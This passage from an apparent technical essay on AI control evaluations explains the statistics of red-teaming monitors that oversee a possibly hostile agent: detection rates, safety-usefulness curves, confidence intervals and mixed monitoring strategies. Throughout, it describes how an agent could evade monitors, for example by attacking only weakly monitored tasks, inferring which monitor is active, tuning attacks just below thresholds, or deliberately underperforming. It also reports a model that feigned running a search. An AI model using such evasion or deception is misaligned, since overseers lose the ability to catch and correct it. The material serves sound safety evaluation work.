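If the rules let the red team choose when to attack, the testers should therefore report results for each kind of task as well as the average. They also need enough runs on the poorly monitored kind. If they spread 500 attack runs at random, only about 50 will fall in the poorly monitored tenth, where a measured detection rate of 25% would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 39%. With 250 runs in that tenth, the range narrows to about 20–31%.

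Dividing the tasks works only if the testers know how to divide them, and the agent may notice a difference they haven't thought of. A more direct test is to show the red team a large set of new tasks, let it choose which ones to attack, and score only those attacks. The score reflects both the monitor's weak spots and the red team's skill at finding them.

### Repeated attempts

An agent that works all year can attack more than once, and how this affects the risk depends mainly on what the company does when it catches an attack.

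Suppose the company withdraws the agent for good after the first catch. Each attempt succeeds uncaught with probability 0.12, gets caught with probability 0.70, or fails uncaught with probability 0.18. After an uncaught failure, the agent is back where it started and can try again. If s is the probability that it eventually succeeds, then

s = 0.12 + 0.18s, which gives s = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70) ≈ 0.146.

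Even with unlimited attempts, the risk rises only from 0.12 to 0.146, because the monitor usually catches the agent within an attempt or two. If the agent continued after a success, it would succeed 0.12/0.70 ≈ 0.17 times on average before the company caught it. This figure is more useful if each success does separate harm.

If nothing follows a catch, the agent can keep trying whatever happens. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts is then

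1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72,

and six attempts are enough to make a success more likely than not. The monitor and its detection rate are the same in both cases.

In practice, the company will withdraw the agent only if the reviewer recognises the attack. Otherwise the weaker model redoes the task and the agent stays at work. Let r be the probability that the reviewer recognises a flagged attack. With unlimited attempts, the agent then eventually succeeds with probability

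s = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70r).

| Chance that the reviewer recognises a flagged attack | Risk over ten attempts | Risk over unlimited attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 50% | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.632 |
| 0% | 0.721 | 1.000 |

A company could therefore reduce its risk over a long deployment by training its reviewers, without changing the monitor. But even perfect reviewers offer limited protection against an agent that attacks only the poorly monitored tasks. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.30 and gets caught with probability 0.25, so the agent succeeds before it is caught with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.55.

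All these figures are based on the assumption that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. If a certain attack either always gets past the monitor or never does, ten attempts with it are no more likely to succeed than one. An agent that learns from its failures would do better than the calculation suggests. Testers can check this assumption by letting the red team make several series of attempts, with whatever feedback the rules allow, and counting how many series contain a success. This takes more attempts, because a series of ten counts as one observation.

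### Base rates and reviewers

Reviewers are less likely to recognise an attack if they almost never see one. If one task in 100,000 is an attack, a monitor with a 70% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate raises about 2,900 false alarms for each true one (2,000/0.70). People who hear these rates may expect most of the monitor's alarms to be real. This mistake, which ignores how rare attacks are, is called the base-rate fallacy.

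Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analysed its consequences for software that looks for intruders in computer networks. By Bayes' theorem, if D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detection software caught 70% of intrusions and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 58% of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% would be real, even if the software caught every intrusion.

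In the running example, about 0.035% of alarms are real. Improving the monitor's detection rate would help little, because even a monitor that caught every attack would raise 2,000 false alarms for each true one. To make half of the alarms real at a detection rate of 70%, the company would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 7 in a million, nearly 3,000 times lower than it is now.

The company can review all of these alarms, but people who have opened thousands of harmless pieces of work may not read the next one carefully. Axelsson found no experiments on this for intrusion detection, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

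This limits what upsampling can measure, because the method assumes that the detection and false alarm rates don't depend on how common attacks are. That is true of a program that scores each piece of work separately, but probably not of a person. In a test with equal numbers of honest and attack runs, about 97% of flagged work would be malicious, so reviewers would soon learn to expect an attack and the test would overestimate r. A company could get a more realistic figure by slipping a few harmless mock attacks into its reviewers' ordinary work. Twenty a year would make up about 1% of what they open, which is still a far higher share than in the example. At that rate, a precise estimate would take years.

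### When no attack succeeds

A strong monitor might stop every attack in the test, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack has a probability u of succeeding uncaught, the probability of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − u)ⁿ. The highest u that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

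(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives u ≈ 3/n when n is large.

By the rule of three in statistics, the success rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6% per attempt, after 500 attack runs without a success. Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of the formula to show that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death before their makers could claim with 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. For a fleet of 100 cars, that is about 12.5 years of continuous driving.

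Whether a 0.6% success rate per attempt is low enough depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If the agent can keep trying after being caught, it has a 6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 45% chance in 100. If the monitor catches 90% of attacks and the first catch ends the deployment, the agent's chance of ever succeeding is only about 0.7%, even with unlimited attempts. To show that the success rate per attempt is no higher than 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 attack runs without a success.

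The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs on the same task often aren't. Suppose the 500 runs consist of ten on each of 50 tasks, and whether an attack succeeds depends entirely on the task. Then the testers have only 50 independent observations, and the limit is 6%. Even with independent runs, the rule covers only attacks like those the red team carried out.

### Forecasting from near misses

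The rule of three treats all clean runs alike, even though some attacks may have come much closer to success than others. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the risk of floods larger than any on record, takes these near misses into account.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to questions that might get a model to do something harmful. A model's answers vary, so each question has some probability p of producing the behaviour, even if the model behaves well every time in a short test. The researchers convert p to a score,

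ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions expected in deployment.

In an invented example, suppose one question in 100 has a p of at least 1.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 6.6%. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.5 and −1.0, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions adds 0.5 to the score. Two more tenfold increases bring the score to 0, which is a p of about 37%. An evaluator who tested 1,000 questions would therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 questions produces the behaviour more than a third of the time.

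Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% would count as accurate if the true value were anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The researchers never made forecasts for more than a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

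A red team could use the same method to estimate the agent's best chance of a successful attack. It would estimate the probability that an attack succeeds uncaught on each of, say, 1,000 tasks, then extrapolate to the highest probability among the year's 100,000 tasks. This would reflect the risk from an attacker who waits for the right moment better than an average would. However, the method assumes that tasks in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt, and an agent that invents a new kind of attack could do much better on the same tasks than forecast.

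Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers, because sampling enough real answers took a lot of computation. To test the forecasts further, Angell and colleagues instead used their weighted estimates for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. Estimates for 30% of the rewordings reliably predicted the worst cases among the rest. But rewording could change the probabilities enormously. For one model, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A test that left out the second wording would have missed nearly all the risk from that question.

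Schwarzer and Niekum identify two ways the forecasts can fail. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, in which case the forecast can be too high or too low. Or deployment may include a rare kind of input that the test lacks, which tends to make the forecast too low. They tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

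The proposed solution is to train the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with hidden traps, without making the worst cases riskier. It might not work for a model that is trying to deceive its testers, since such a model might learn to be predictable only on the kinds of input used in training.

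Researchers can also estimate a rare probability directly instead of extrapolating to it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) recommends extrapolation for forecasting when rare failures might appear at scale, and direct estimation for individual rare events. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate a rare event's probability directly by breaking the event into a chain of more common ones. They start with random prompts, keep the most extreme tenth or so, generate similar prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each of three steps keeps one prompt in ten and a fifth of the final group shows the behaviour, the behaviour's estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

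This took as few as 200 evaluations for behaviours such as extremely long answers. In a control evaluation, the steps could be successively lower suspicion scores, provided the red team is allowed to see the scores. But the result depends on where the random prompts come from, and Eshra and colleagues drew theirs from a mathematical construction. They say their figures are suitable for comparing models but warn against reading them as rates in real use.

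OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and this happened 35.2 times per 100,000 instead of the forecast 1.7. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live system.

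Williams and colleagues sampled conversations in the proportions in which they occur, so they could measure only fairly common behaviours. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. For such failures, they suggest choosing conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting the estimated rate for that selection. This would still miss a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked, if the old conversations give the new model no opportunity to use it.

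## Drawing the safety-usefulness curve

So far, the running example has used one setting, a false alarm rate of 2%. The company could flag more of the agent's work and catch more attacks, or flag less and keep more of the agent's solutions. To compare these choices, testers measure safety and usefulness at several settings and plot one against the other.

They repeat these steps for each setting:

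1. The blue team scores a set of honest runs and picks the threshold that gives the intended false alarm rate.
2. The red team learns the threshold and adapts its attacks to it on the practice tasks.
3. The referee runs both teams' work on the scoring tasks, measuring usefulness on new honest runs and safety on attack runs.

The blue team uses honest runs to set the threshold because it can get plenty of them and they resemble most of what the monitor will check in deployment. An honest agent doesn't react to the threshold, so the testers can reuse the same honest runs for every setting, which they can't do with the attack runs.

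### Setting the threshold

Suppose we have 500 honest runs and a target false alarm rate of 2%. If we choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than ten of those runs, the true false alarm rate will exceed 2% about half the time, because the threshold fits chance variation in one sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 data sets with a target of 5%, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false alarm rate below 5%.

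Their alternative is to leave a safety margin. If k of n honest runs score above the threshold, the probability that the true false alarm rate exceeds α is at most

C(n, 0)(1 − α)ⁿ + C(n, 1)α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k)αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With 500 honest runs and a limit of 2%, the chance of exceeding the limit is 2.8% if the blue team allows four flags and 6.5% if it allows five. A team that accepts a 5% chance can therefore allow only four, or 0.8% of the runs. With 5,000 honest runs it could allow 83, or about 1.7%. With fewer than 149, even a threshold equal to the highest score in the sample would carry more than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit.

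The margin raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more attacks. The margin makes sense for a company whose reviewers can't take on any extra work. Testers who only want to draw the curve can use the simple rule and plot each point at the false alarm rate they measure on separate honest runs.

### Why each threshold needs new attacks

A much quicker way to draw a curve starts with a monitor's scores for a few hundred honest runs and a few hundred attack runs. A program sorts the runs by score, then lowers the threshold step by step, counting how many runs of each kind score above it. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) gives a version that needs only one pass through the data. It adds a point only after counting all the runs with the same score, because the curve would otherwise depend on the order of tied runs.

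The quick method works well for a medical test, because a tumour doesn't change when the hospital lowers its threshold. It overstates safety against an attacker who knows the threshold, because the attacker will adapt to it.

For example, suppose the red team has tuned its attacks against a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate, at which the monitor flags 70% of them. Many of the missed attacks will score just below the threshold, because the red team had no reason to make them less suspicious. If the blue team lowers the threshold until the false alarm rate is 5%, it will catch most of these, and the detection rate calculated from the stored scores might be 92%. A red team that knew about the new threshold would hide its attacks a little better and might keep the detection rate down to 85%. If 40% of missed attacks succeed either way, the risk per attack calculated from the stored scores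 is 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032, but the true risk is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

Raising the threshold causes a different error. Attacks designed for a 10% false alarm rate have to be very cautious, and perhaps only 20% of those the monitor misses do the intended harm. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor might flag half of these cautious attacks, which gives a risk of 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. A red team preparing for the 1% setting would attack more boldly. The monitor might catch 60% of its attacks, but 40% of the rest would work, which gives a risk of 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

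In both cases, reusing attacks overstates safety, because the reused attacks can't do better than the best attack against the threshold in use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues objected to testing new defences with old attacks. Their objection applies here because changing the threshold gives a red team that works close to it a new defence to beat.

The old attacks are still worth keeping, because the referee can score every attack at every setting and report the lowest safety found at each. This takes little extra effort when the monitor reads finished work. It also shows when the red team has missed a better attack. For example, a red team might hold detection to 65% at a 5% false alarm rate but only to 70% at 2%. The threshold is higher at 2%, and raising it never increases detection of a given attack, so the attacks from the 5% setting would be caught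 at most 65% of the time there too, apart from sampling error.

Testing four settings with 500 attack runs each takes 2,000 runs, plus the red team's time to adapt to each setting. Testers can save effort by choosing settings that require about as many reviews as the company could afford.

### The curve for monitor A

Call the monitor in the running example monitor A. At a false alarm rate f and a detection rate d,

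usefulness = 0.8 − 0.3f, and risk per attack = 0.4(1 − d).

This assumes that at every setting, 40% of missed attacks succeed. The referee would check this in a real test. The table's last column shows how many solved tasks the company loses each year for every extra 0.01 of safety, relative to the row above.

| Arrangement | Detection rate | Safety against one attack | Usefulness | Tasks lost per extra 0.01 of safety |
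|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitoring | 0% | 0.60 | 80.0% | – |
| A at 1% false alarms | 60% | 0.84 | 79.7% | 12.5 |
| A at 2% | 70% | 0.88 | 79.4% | 75 |
| A at 5% | 85% | 0.94 | 78.5% | 150 |
| A at 10% | 90% | 0.96 | 77.0% | 750 |
| Weaker model does every task | – | 1.00 | 50.0% | 6,750 |

The two end points need no red team beyond the one that established the 40% success rate. Giving every task to the weaker model has the same effect as flagging everything, and the formula gives the same usefulness, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

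Further along the curve, the same gain in safety means giving up more tasks. Raising the false alarm rate from 0 to 1% increases safety by 0.24 and loses 300 tasks a year, while going from 5% to 10% increases it by only 0.02 and loses another 1,500. These figures don't account for reviewers' time. In this example, reviewers can handle only about 2,000 pieces of work a year, but a 5% false alarm rate would require them to open 5,000.

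### Dominated settings and the convex hull

A second invented monitor, B, is worse than A at low false alarm rates and better at high ones.

| False alarm rate | Usefulness | Detection by A | Detection by B | Safety with A | Safety with B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 79.7% | 60% | 40% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 79.4% | 70% | 60% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 78.5% | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 77.0% | 90% | 97% | 0.96 | 0.988 |

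One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both safety and usefulness and better on one of them. A at 1% dominates B at 2%, because both have a safety of 0.84 and A at 1% is slightly more useful. B at 5% likewise dominates A at 10%. A company that has both monitors can ignore every dominated setting, which leaves A at 1% and 2%, B at 5% and 10%, and the two end points.

A company can also combine settings. If it uses A at 2% for a random two thirds of tasks and B at 5% for the rest, then

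false alarm rate = 2/3 × 2% + 1/3 × 5% = 3%,

detection rate = 2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.90 ≈ 0.767.

Safety is about 0.907 and usefulness is 79.1%. Neither monitor does as well alone. If the company reaches 3% by mixing the 2% and 5% settings of one monitor, detection is 0.75 with A and 0.70 with B.

Mixing can also beat a setting that no other single setting dominates. Suppose B had a threshold with a 3% false alarm rate and 72% detection. It would catch more attacks than A at 2% and raise fewer false alarms than B at 5%, but it would still be a poor choice because mixing those two settings catches 76.7% of attacks at the same 3% false alarm rate.

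The results a company can reach by mixing form the convex hull of the measured points, which is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. On a graph, its outer edge looks like a rubber band stretched around the points. The safety-usefulness frontier is the part of the edge where a company can't raise one measure without lowering the other. Provost and Fawcett draw the hull with false alarm and detection rates on the axes, but in this example usefulness and safety are straight-line functions of those rates, so the same settings lie on the edge.

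They proved that if a company prefers more detection and fewer false alarms, then however it weighs the two, some point on the edge is at least as good as any arrangement it has measured. They also proved that the edge contains the best choice for a workforce that can handle a fixed number of cases. With enough reviewers for about 3,000 pieces of work a year, the company in the example would choose the mixture. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) used the same construction to compare AI agents on cost and accuracy, and found that some complex agents cost orders of magnitude more than simple ones without being more accurate.

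Choosing randomly between two arrangements gives, on average, the weighted average of their results, so adjusting the weights can reach any point on the line between them. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for a single random draw that decides which policy handles every case. Provost and Fawcett instead toss a weighted coin for each case. Both methods give the same average, but a company that can review 3,000 pieces of work needs a draw for each task, because a single draw would give it either 2,000 or 5,000 false alarms for the year.

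### Keeping the draw secret

The figure of 0.767 holds only if the agent can't tell which monitor will read its work. An agent that can tell will wait for a task under A and face a detection rate of 0.70. Safety then falls to 0.88, while the false alarm rate stays at 3%. Using A at a 2% false alarm rate for every task would give the company the same safety and 300 more solved tasks a year.

The agent might learn which monitor is in use if the company switches on a fixed schedule, or if one monitor takes noticeably longer to respond. When the monitor reads finished work, the company can prevent this by choosing the monitor at random after the agent submits the work. Prevention is harder when the monitor watches each command, because the agent may be able to tell the monitors apart by when they interrupt.

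If the draw stays secret, detection may even be higher than 0.767. The rates of 0.70 and 0.90 come from attacks designed for A and B separately, but a single attack on the mixture has to get past whichever monitor the draw selects. Perhaps B would catch 96% of the attacks designed for A, and A would catch 88% of those designed for B. The mixture would then detect

2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.96 ≈ 0.787

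of the attacks designed for A and about 0.887 of those designed for B. A compromise between them might do better for the attacker, but it couldn't bring detection below 0.767 if 0.70 and 0.90 really are the lowest rates that any attack can achieve against each monitor. Since a red team may have missed the best attack on either, the referee should let it attack the mixture directly as well.

In a more dramatic case from research on adversarial examples, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) describes choosing at random between two image classifiers, so that any attack has a one-half chance of failing. *Randomization matters* (2020) argues that a simple random mixture of defences can improve on any fixed defence, although it assumes attackers don't randomise.

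Since each point on the true frontier is the value of a game, the blue team may have to randomise to reach it. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), for example, the defender's best strategy is to choose at random among several thresholds, which limits its worst-case loss.

### How precise the points are

Evaluators often leave out error bars. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating them, criticises language model evaluation research for largely treating scores as exact. Every point on a safety-usefulness curve has error in both its safety score and its usefulness score.

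If a monitor flags ten of 500 honest runs, the observed false alarm rate is 2%. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% interval of

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500),

or about 0.8% to 3.2%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this formula is erratic, and that textbook advice about when to trust it is misleading. They recommended the Wilson interval as one of two good choices for small samples. It includes every rate p that satisfies

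|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The Wilson formula calculates the sampling error from each candidate rate p, while the textbook formula uses the observed rate. For ten flags in 500 runs, the Wilson interval is about 1.1% to 3.6%. The textbook formula fails when a monitor flags nothing, because it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of the tests it examines has only 20 questions.

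For the company, the interval means it could have between 1,100 and 3,600 false alarms a year, when its reviewers can handle about 2,000. Usefulness changes little, falling from 79.7% to 78.9%. The easiest way to narrow the interval is to do more honest runs, since they don't need a red team. With 100 flags in 5,000 runs, the interval would be about 1.6–2.4%.

The safety estimates are less certain. If 60 of 500 attacks succeed uncaught, safety is 0.88, with an interval from about 0.85 to 0.91. If 80 succeed at the 1% setting, safety is 0.84, with an interval from about 0.81 to 0.87. The intervals overlap, even though the curve shows a clear step between the two values. Mixing A and B raises detection by 1.7 percentage points over A alone, which is too small to see clearly in a test of this size because the margin of error on A's 70% detection rate is about four points.

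The testers also have to estimate the agent's success rate. If it solves 400 of 500 tasks, its true rate could be from about 76% to 83%, a much wider range than the 0.6 percentage points lost to monitoring. This error moves all the monitored agent's points on the curve up or down almost together, so it matters much less for choosing a threshold than for comparing the agent with the weaker model, where it matters a good deal.

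### Clustered runs and the bootstrap

These intervals are too narrow if the testers repeat runs on the same tasks, because those runs aren't independent. Attacks that follow the same plan also tend to succeed or fail together.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. The standard error measures how much an average would vary from one sample to another. If s(i, c) is the score of run i in cluster c, m is the average score and n is the number of runs, then

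clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ (s(i, c) − m)(s(j, c) − m),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs in the same cluster. If runs in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller tried this on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

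In the earlier case of 500 attack runs, ten on each of 50 tasks, a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same task would increase the standard error by a factor of

√(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9.

The margin around the 12% risk would then widen from about 2.8 percentage points to 5.5. More runs on the same tasks would help only a little, so the testers should add tasks. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. A referee could likewise report the number of tasks and attack plans, since a reader may not realize that 500 attacks came from only six plans.

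Testers can use the bootstrap to estimate the sampling error of a whole curve, or of a mixture chosen from it, since there is no simple formula for either. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the data they already have. To keep related runs together, testers draw 50 tasks at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, and include all the runs on each task they draw. They recalculate the curve from this new sample and repeat the process, say, 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results at each false alarm rate gives the interval.

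Medical researchers use this method when one patient contributes several measurements. *Imaging-Based Pre-Operative Differentiation of Ovarian Tumours* resampled patients rather than tumours, because some patients had more than one, and used 1,000 resamples to calculate an interval for the detection rate at each point on the curve. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* compared ways of resampling on simulated data and on blood tests from pigs. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws each measurement separately, worked only when differences between individuals were negligible. Drawing whole individuals produced intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time or more. Also resampling the measurements within each individual gave wider intervals that contained the true value more often.

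Testers in a control evaluation should keep each threshold fixed while they resample. If they recalculated the thresholds each time, they would test attacks against thresholds the red team had not prepared for.

The edge of the convex hull is also biased upward, because it passes through the points that look best. With two monitors at a dozen settings each, some points will be too high by luck, and the hull will tend to include them. The referee can correct for this by choosing the settings from one set of runs and measuring them again on another. None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that a stronger red team would have found better attacks.

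### The dispute over usefulness

Testers measure safety with a hostile agent and usefulness with a well-behaved one, so each point on the curve combines results from two incompatible situations. Critics of control research object that the usefulness figure is too high for a hostile agent, which is the case the monitoring is meant for. With a hostile agent, the company may get much less than 79.4% of its work done.

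A hostile agent may deliberately solve fewer tasks than it can. If it solved only 70% of tasks when it could solve 80%, usefulness with A at 2% would be 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 50% = 69.6%. Honest runs may not reveal this, since the agent could do its best in the test and hold back later.

Catching the agent also has a cost. If the monitor catches it after three months and the weaker model does the remaining work, usefulness for the year is

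0.25 × 79.4% + 0.75 × 50% ≈ 57.4%.

The company loses about 22,000 solved tasks, compared with the 600 it loses to false alarms. Even if it gave this only a 5% chance, it would expect to lose about 1,100 tasks.

The real loss of usefulness could be greater. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* acknowledges that the organisation's original method for control evaluations assumed a developer would be content to stop using a model once it was confident that the model was hostile. At minimum, Redwood recommends that a developer in this position tell the public, halt nearly all use of every model of similar or greater ability, and resume only if independent experts judge that resuming is the developer's best way to reduce risk. Investigation and retraining could take months, and the replacement might need stricter monitoring or turn out to be hostile too.

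A related complaint is that researchers can improve the curve without making a hostile model much easier to stop. The essay *the changing north star of ai control* raises the concern that safety-usefulness frontiers are becoming a number to optimise, with little connection to how quickly a company can catch such a model. After the monitor flags the model, investigation and legal review could take weeks while the model keeps working. This delay matters most if the model can attack repeatedly, because the safety figure of 0.88 covers only a single attack.

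Defenders of the usual measure reply that a hostile agent has good reasons to do honest work most of the time. If it attacks only rarely, its usefulness before it is caught will be close to that of an honest agent. In many tests the harm is also unrelated to the task, so the red team gains nothing by doing the task badly. If the red team could score points by reducing usefulness, it might answer every question wrongly, but a company would soon notice such an agent, and training would discourage the behaviour.

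Counting the shutdown as lost usefulness would also lower a monitor's score for catching a hostile agent, which is the main benefit of monitoring. A hostile agent might attack once, after three months, and otherwise do honest work. With A at 2%, the expected usefulness would be 0.70 × 57.4% + 0.30 × 79.4%, or about 64%. With no monitoring it would be 80%, because the agent would go uncaught and keep working all year.

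The argument about withheld work is also weaker than it looks if the aim is to measure how much monitoring reduces usefulness. If the agent solves only 70% of tasks, monitoring lowers that to 69.6%, a loss of 0.4 points rather than the 0.6 measured in the honest runs. The honest runs therefore overstate usefulness, but their estimate of the loss from monitoring is nearly right. They also overstate the agent's advantage over the weaker model by more, since it is 19.6 points here, not 29.4.

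There is also a general reason to evaluate the two cases separately. *Protocol evaluations*, an essay on testing plans for using dangerous AI, writes the expected value of a plan as

P(well-behaved) × value if well-behaved + P(hostile) × value if hostile.

Testers can estimate the two values without agreeing on the probabilities. The essay suggests it may be best to reason about the parts separately instead of combining them into one number.

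The economists Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse a similar choice in *Friend or Foe*. Someone must decide which facts about patients to show an AI before it advises on treatment, without knowing whether the AI is helpful or hostile. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. Giving the AI more information improves the best possible result and worsens the worst, and they work out the frontier between these two results. When every group of patients clearly needs the treatment or clearly doesn't, the frontier is a straight line from full trust to no trust. For groups with a more even split, it bends at a point between full trust and no trust.

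This supports using two axes, because the company has to choose its monitoring before it knows what kind of agent it has. But the two axes in *Friend or Foe* measure the full result for patients in each case. A control evaluation records only the work done by a well-behaved agent and the harm done by a hostile one. The critics are right that this leaves out the work a hostile agent fails to do.

How much this matters depends on the harm. The usual measure is reasonable when the harm is a single act unrelated to the task, such as stealing data while fixing a program. It fails when the harm is bad work itself, such as when an agent doing safety research quietly steers the research in the wrong direction. Testers then need to measure the quality of the work in the attack runs too, as some control researchers already do. For other harms, a company could keep the usual curve and publish its estimate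 of the losses from a shutdown alongside it.

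## Comparing two monitoring arrangements

Choosing between two monitors is easy if one of them is safer at every level of usefulness. Suppose another invented monitor, C, detects 50% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, 65% at 2%, 80% at 5% and 88% at 10%. Monitor A detects more at each of these rates, so its curve lies above C's. A company that wants both safety and usefulness should prefer A however it weighs the two, unless C has an advantage not shown on the graph, such as being cheaper to run.

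According to *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), comparing options by dominance requires fewer assumptions about what the decision-maker wants than any other comparison. Cruder methods can contradict it. In one of the review's examples, comparing averages favours one set of options even though every option in it is worse than some option in the other set. Testers could make the same mistake by averaging each monitor's safety over the settings they happened to try.

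One method is rarely best at every false-alarm rate, though. Provost and Fawcett looked at a study that compared six learning methods on six medical data sets, and no method was best at every rate on any of them. In their own tests on ten other data sets, they found such a method for only one.

Neither A nor B is clearly better either. If the company mixes neighbouring settings of the same monitor to reach the false alarm rates between them, the curves cross at a rate of 4%, where both monitors detect 80% of attacks.

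### Choosing when the curves cross

One option is to compare the safety of the two arrangements at the company's audit budget. If reviewers can check 2,000 pieces of work a year, the company should choose A, which detects 70% of attacks at a 2% false alarm rate, compared with 60% for B. If they can check 5,000, it should choose B, which detects 90%, compared with 85% for A.

Provost and Fawcett give an example in which the better program depends on how many cases staff can open. Two programs rank 100 cases, half of which need action. The first recognises 20 of the cases that need action and puts them at the top. The second recognises 20 harmless cases and puts them at the bottom. Both order the rest at random. Staff who can open fewer than 50 cases should use the first program, and staff who can open more than 50 should use the second.

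Comparing the two monitoring arrangements at the company's audit budget makes sense if the company can't hire more reviewers. If it can, the comparison leaves out the more important decision of how many to hire.

The company could instead set a limit on risk and choose the monitor that gives the most usefulness within it. If it accepts a risk of 0.12 per attack, usefulness is 79.4% with A and 79.1% with B, so choosing A means 300 more solved tasks a year. If the limit is 0.06, usefulness is 78.5% with A and 78.65% with B, so choosing B means 150 more. This rule gives no credit for safety beyond the limit, and somebody has to justify the limit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says that a legal cap on the risk of an AI takeover would lead developers to trade safety against usefulness efficiently, but it considers such a cap unlikely because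 a government that agreed with the essay's risk estimates would take much more drastic action.

To decide how much safety is worth buying, the company has to put a price on the harm. Let p be the chance that the agent attacks once during the year, H the cost of a successful attack, and V the value of a year's fully solved work, or 100,000 solved tasks. A stricter setting pays for itself if

p × (fall in risk per attack) × H > (fall in usefulness) × V.

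Moving A from a 2% false alarm rate to 5% costs 0.9 percentage points of usefulness and cuts the risk per attack from 0.12 to 0.06. If p is 1%, the move pays when

0.01 × 0.06 × H > 0.009 × V, which gives H > 15V.

The harm would have to cost the company the value of 1.5 million solved tasks. If the chance of an attack were 10%, the threshold would fall to 1.5V. The stricter setting also adds 3,000 reviews a year. If each review costs a tenth of a solved task's value, the threshold at p = 1% rises from 15V to 20V.

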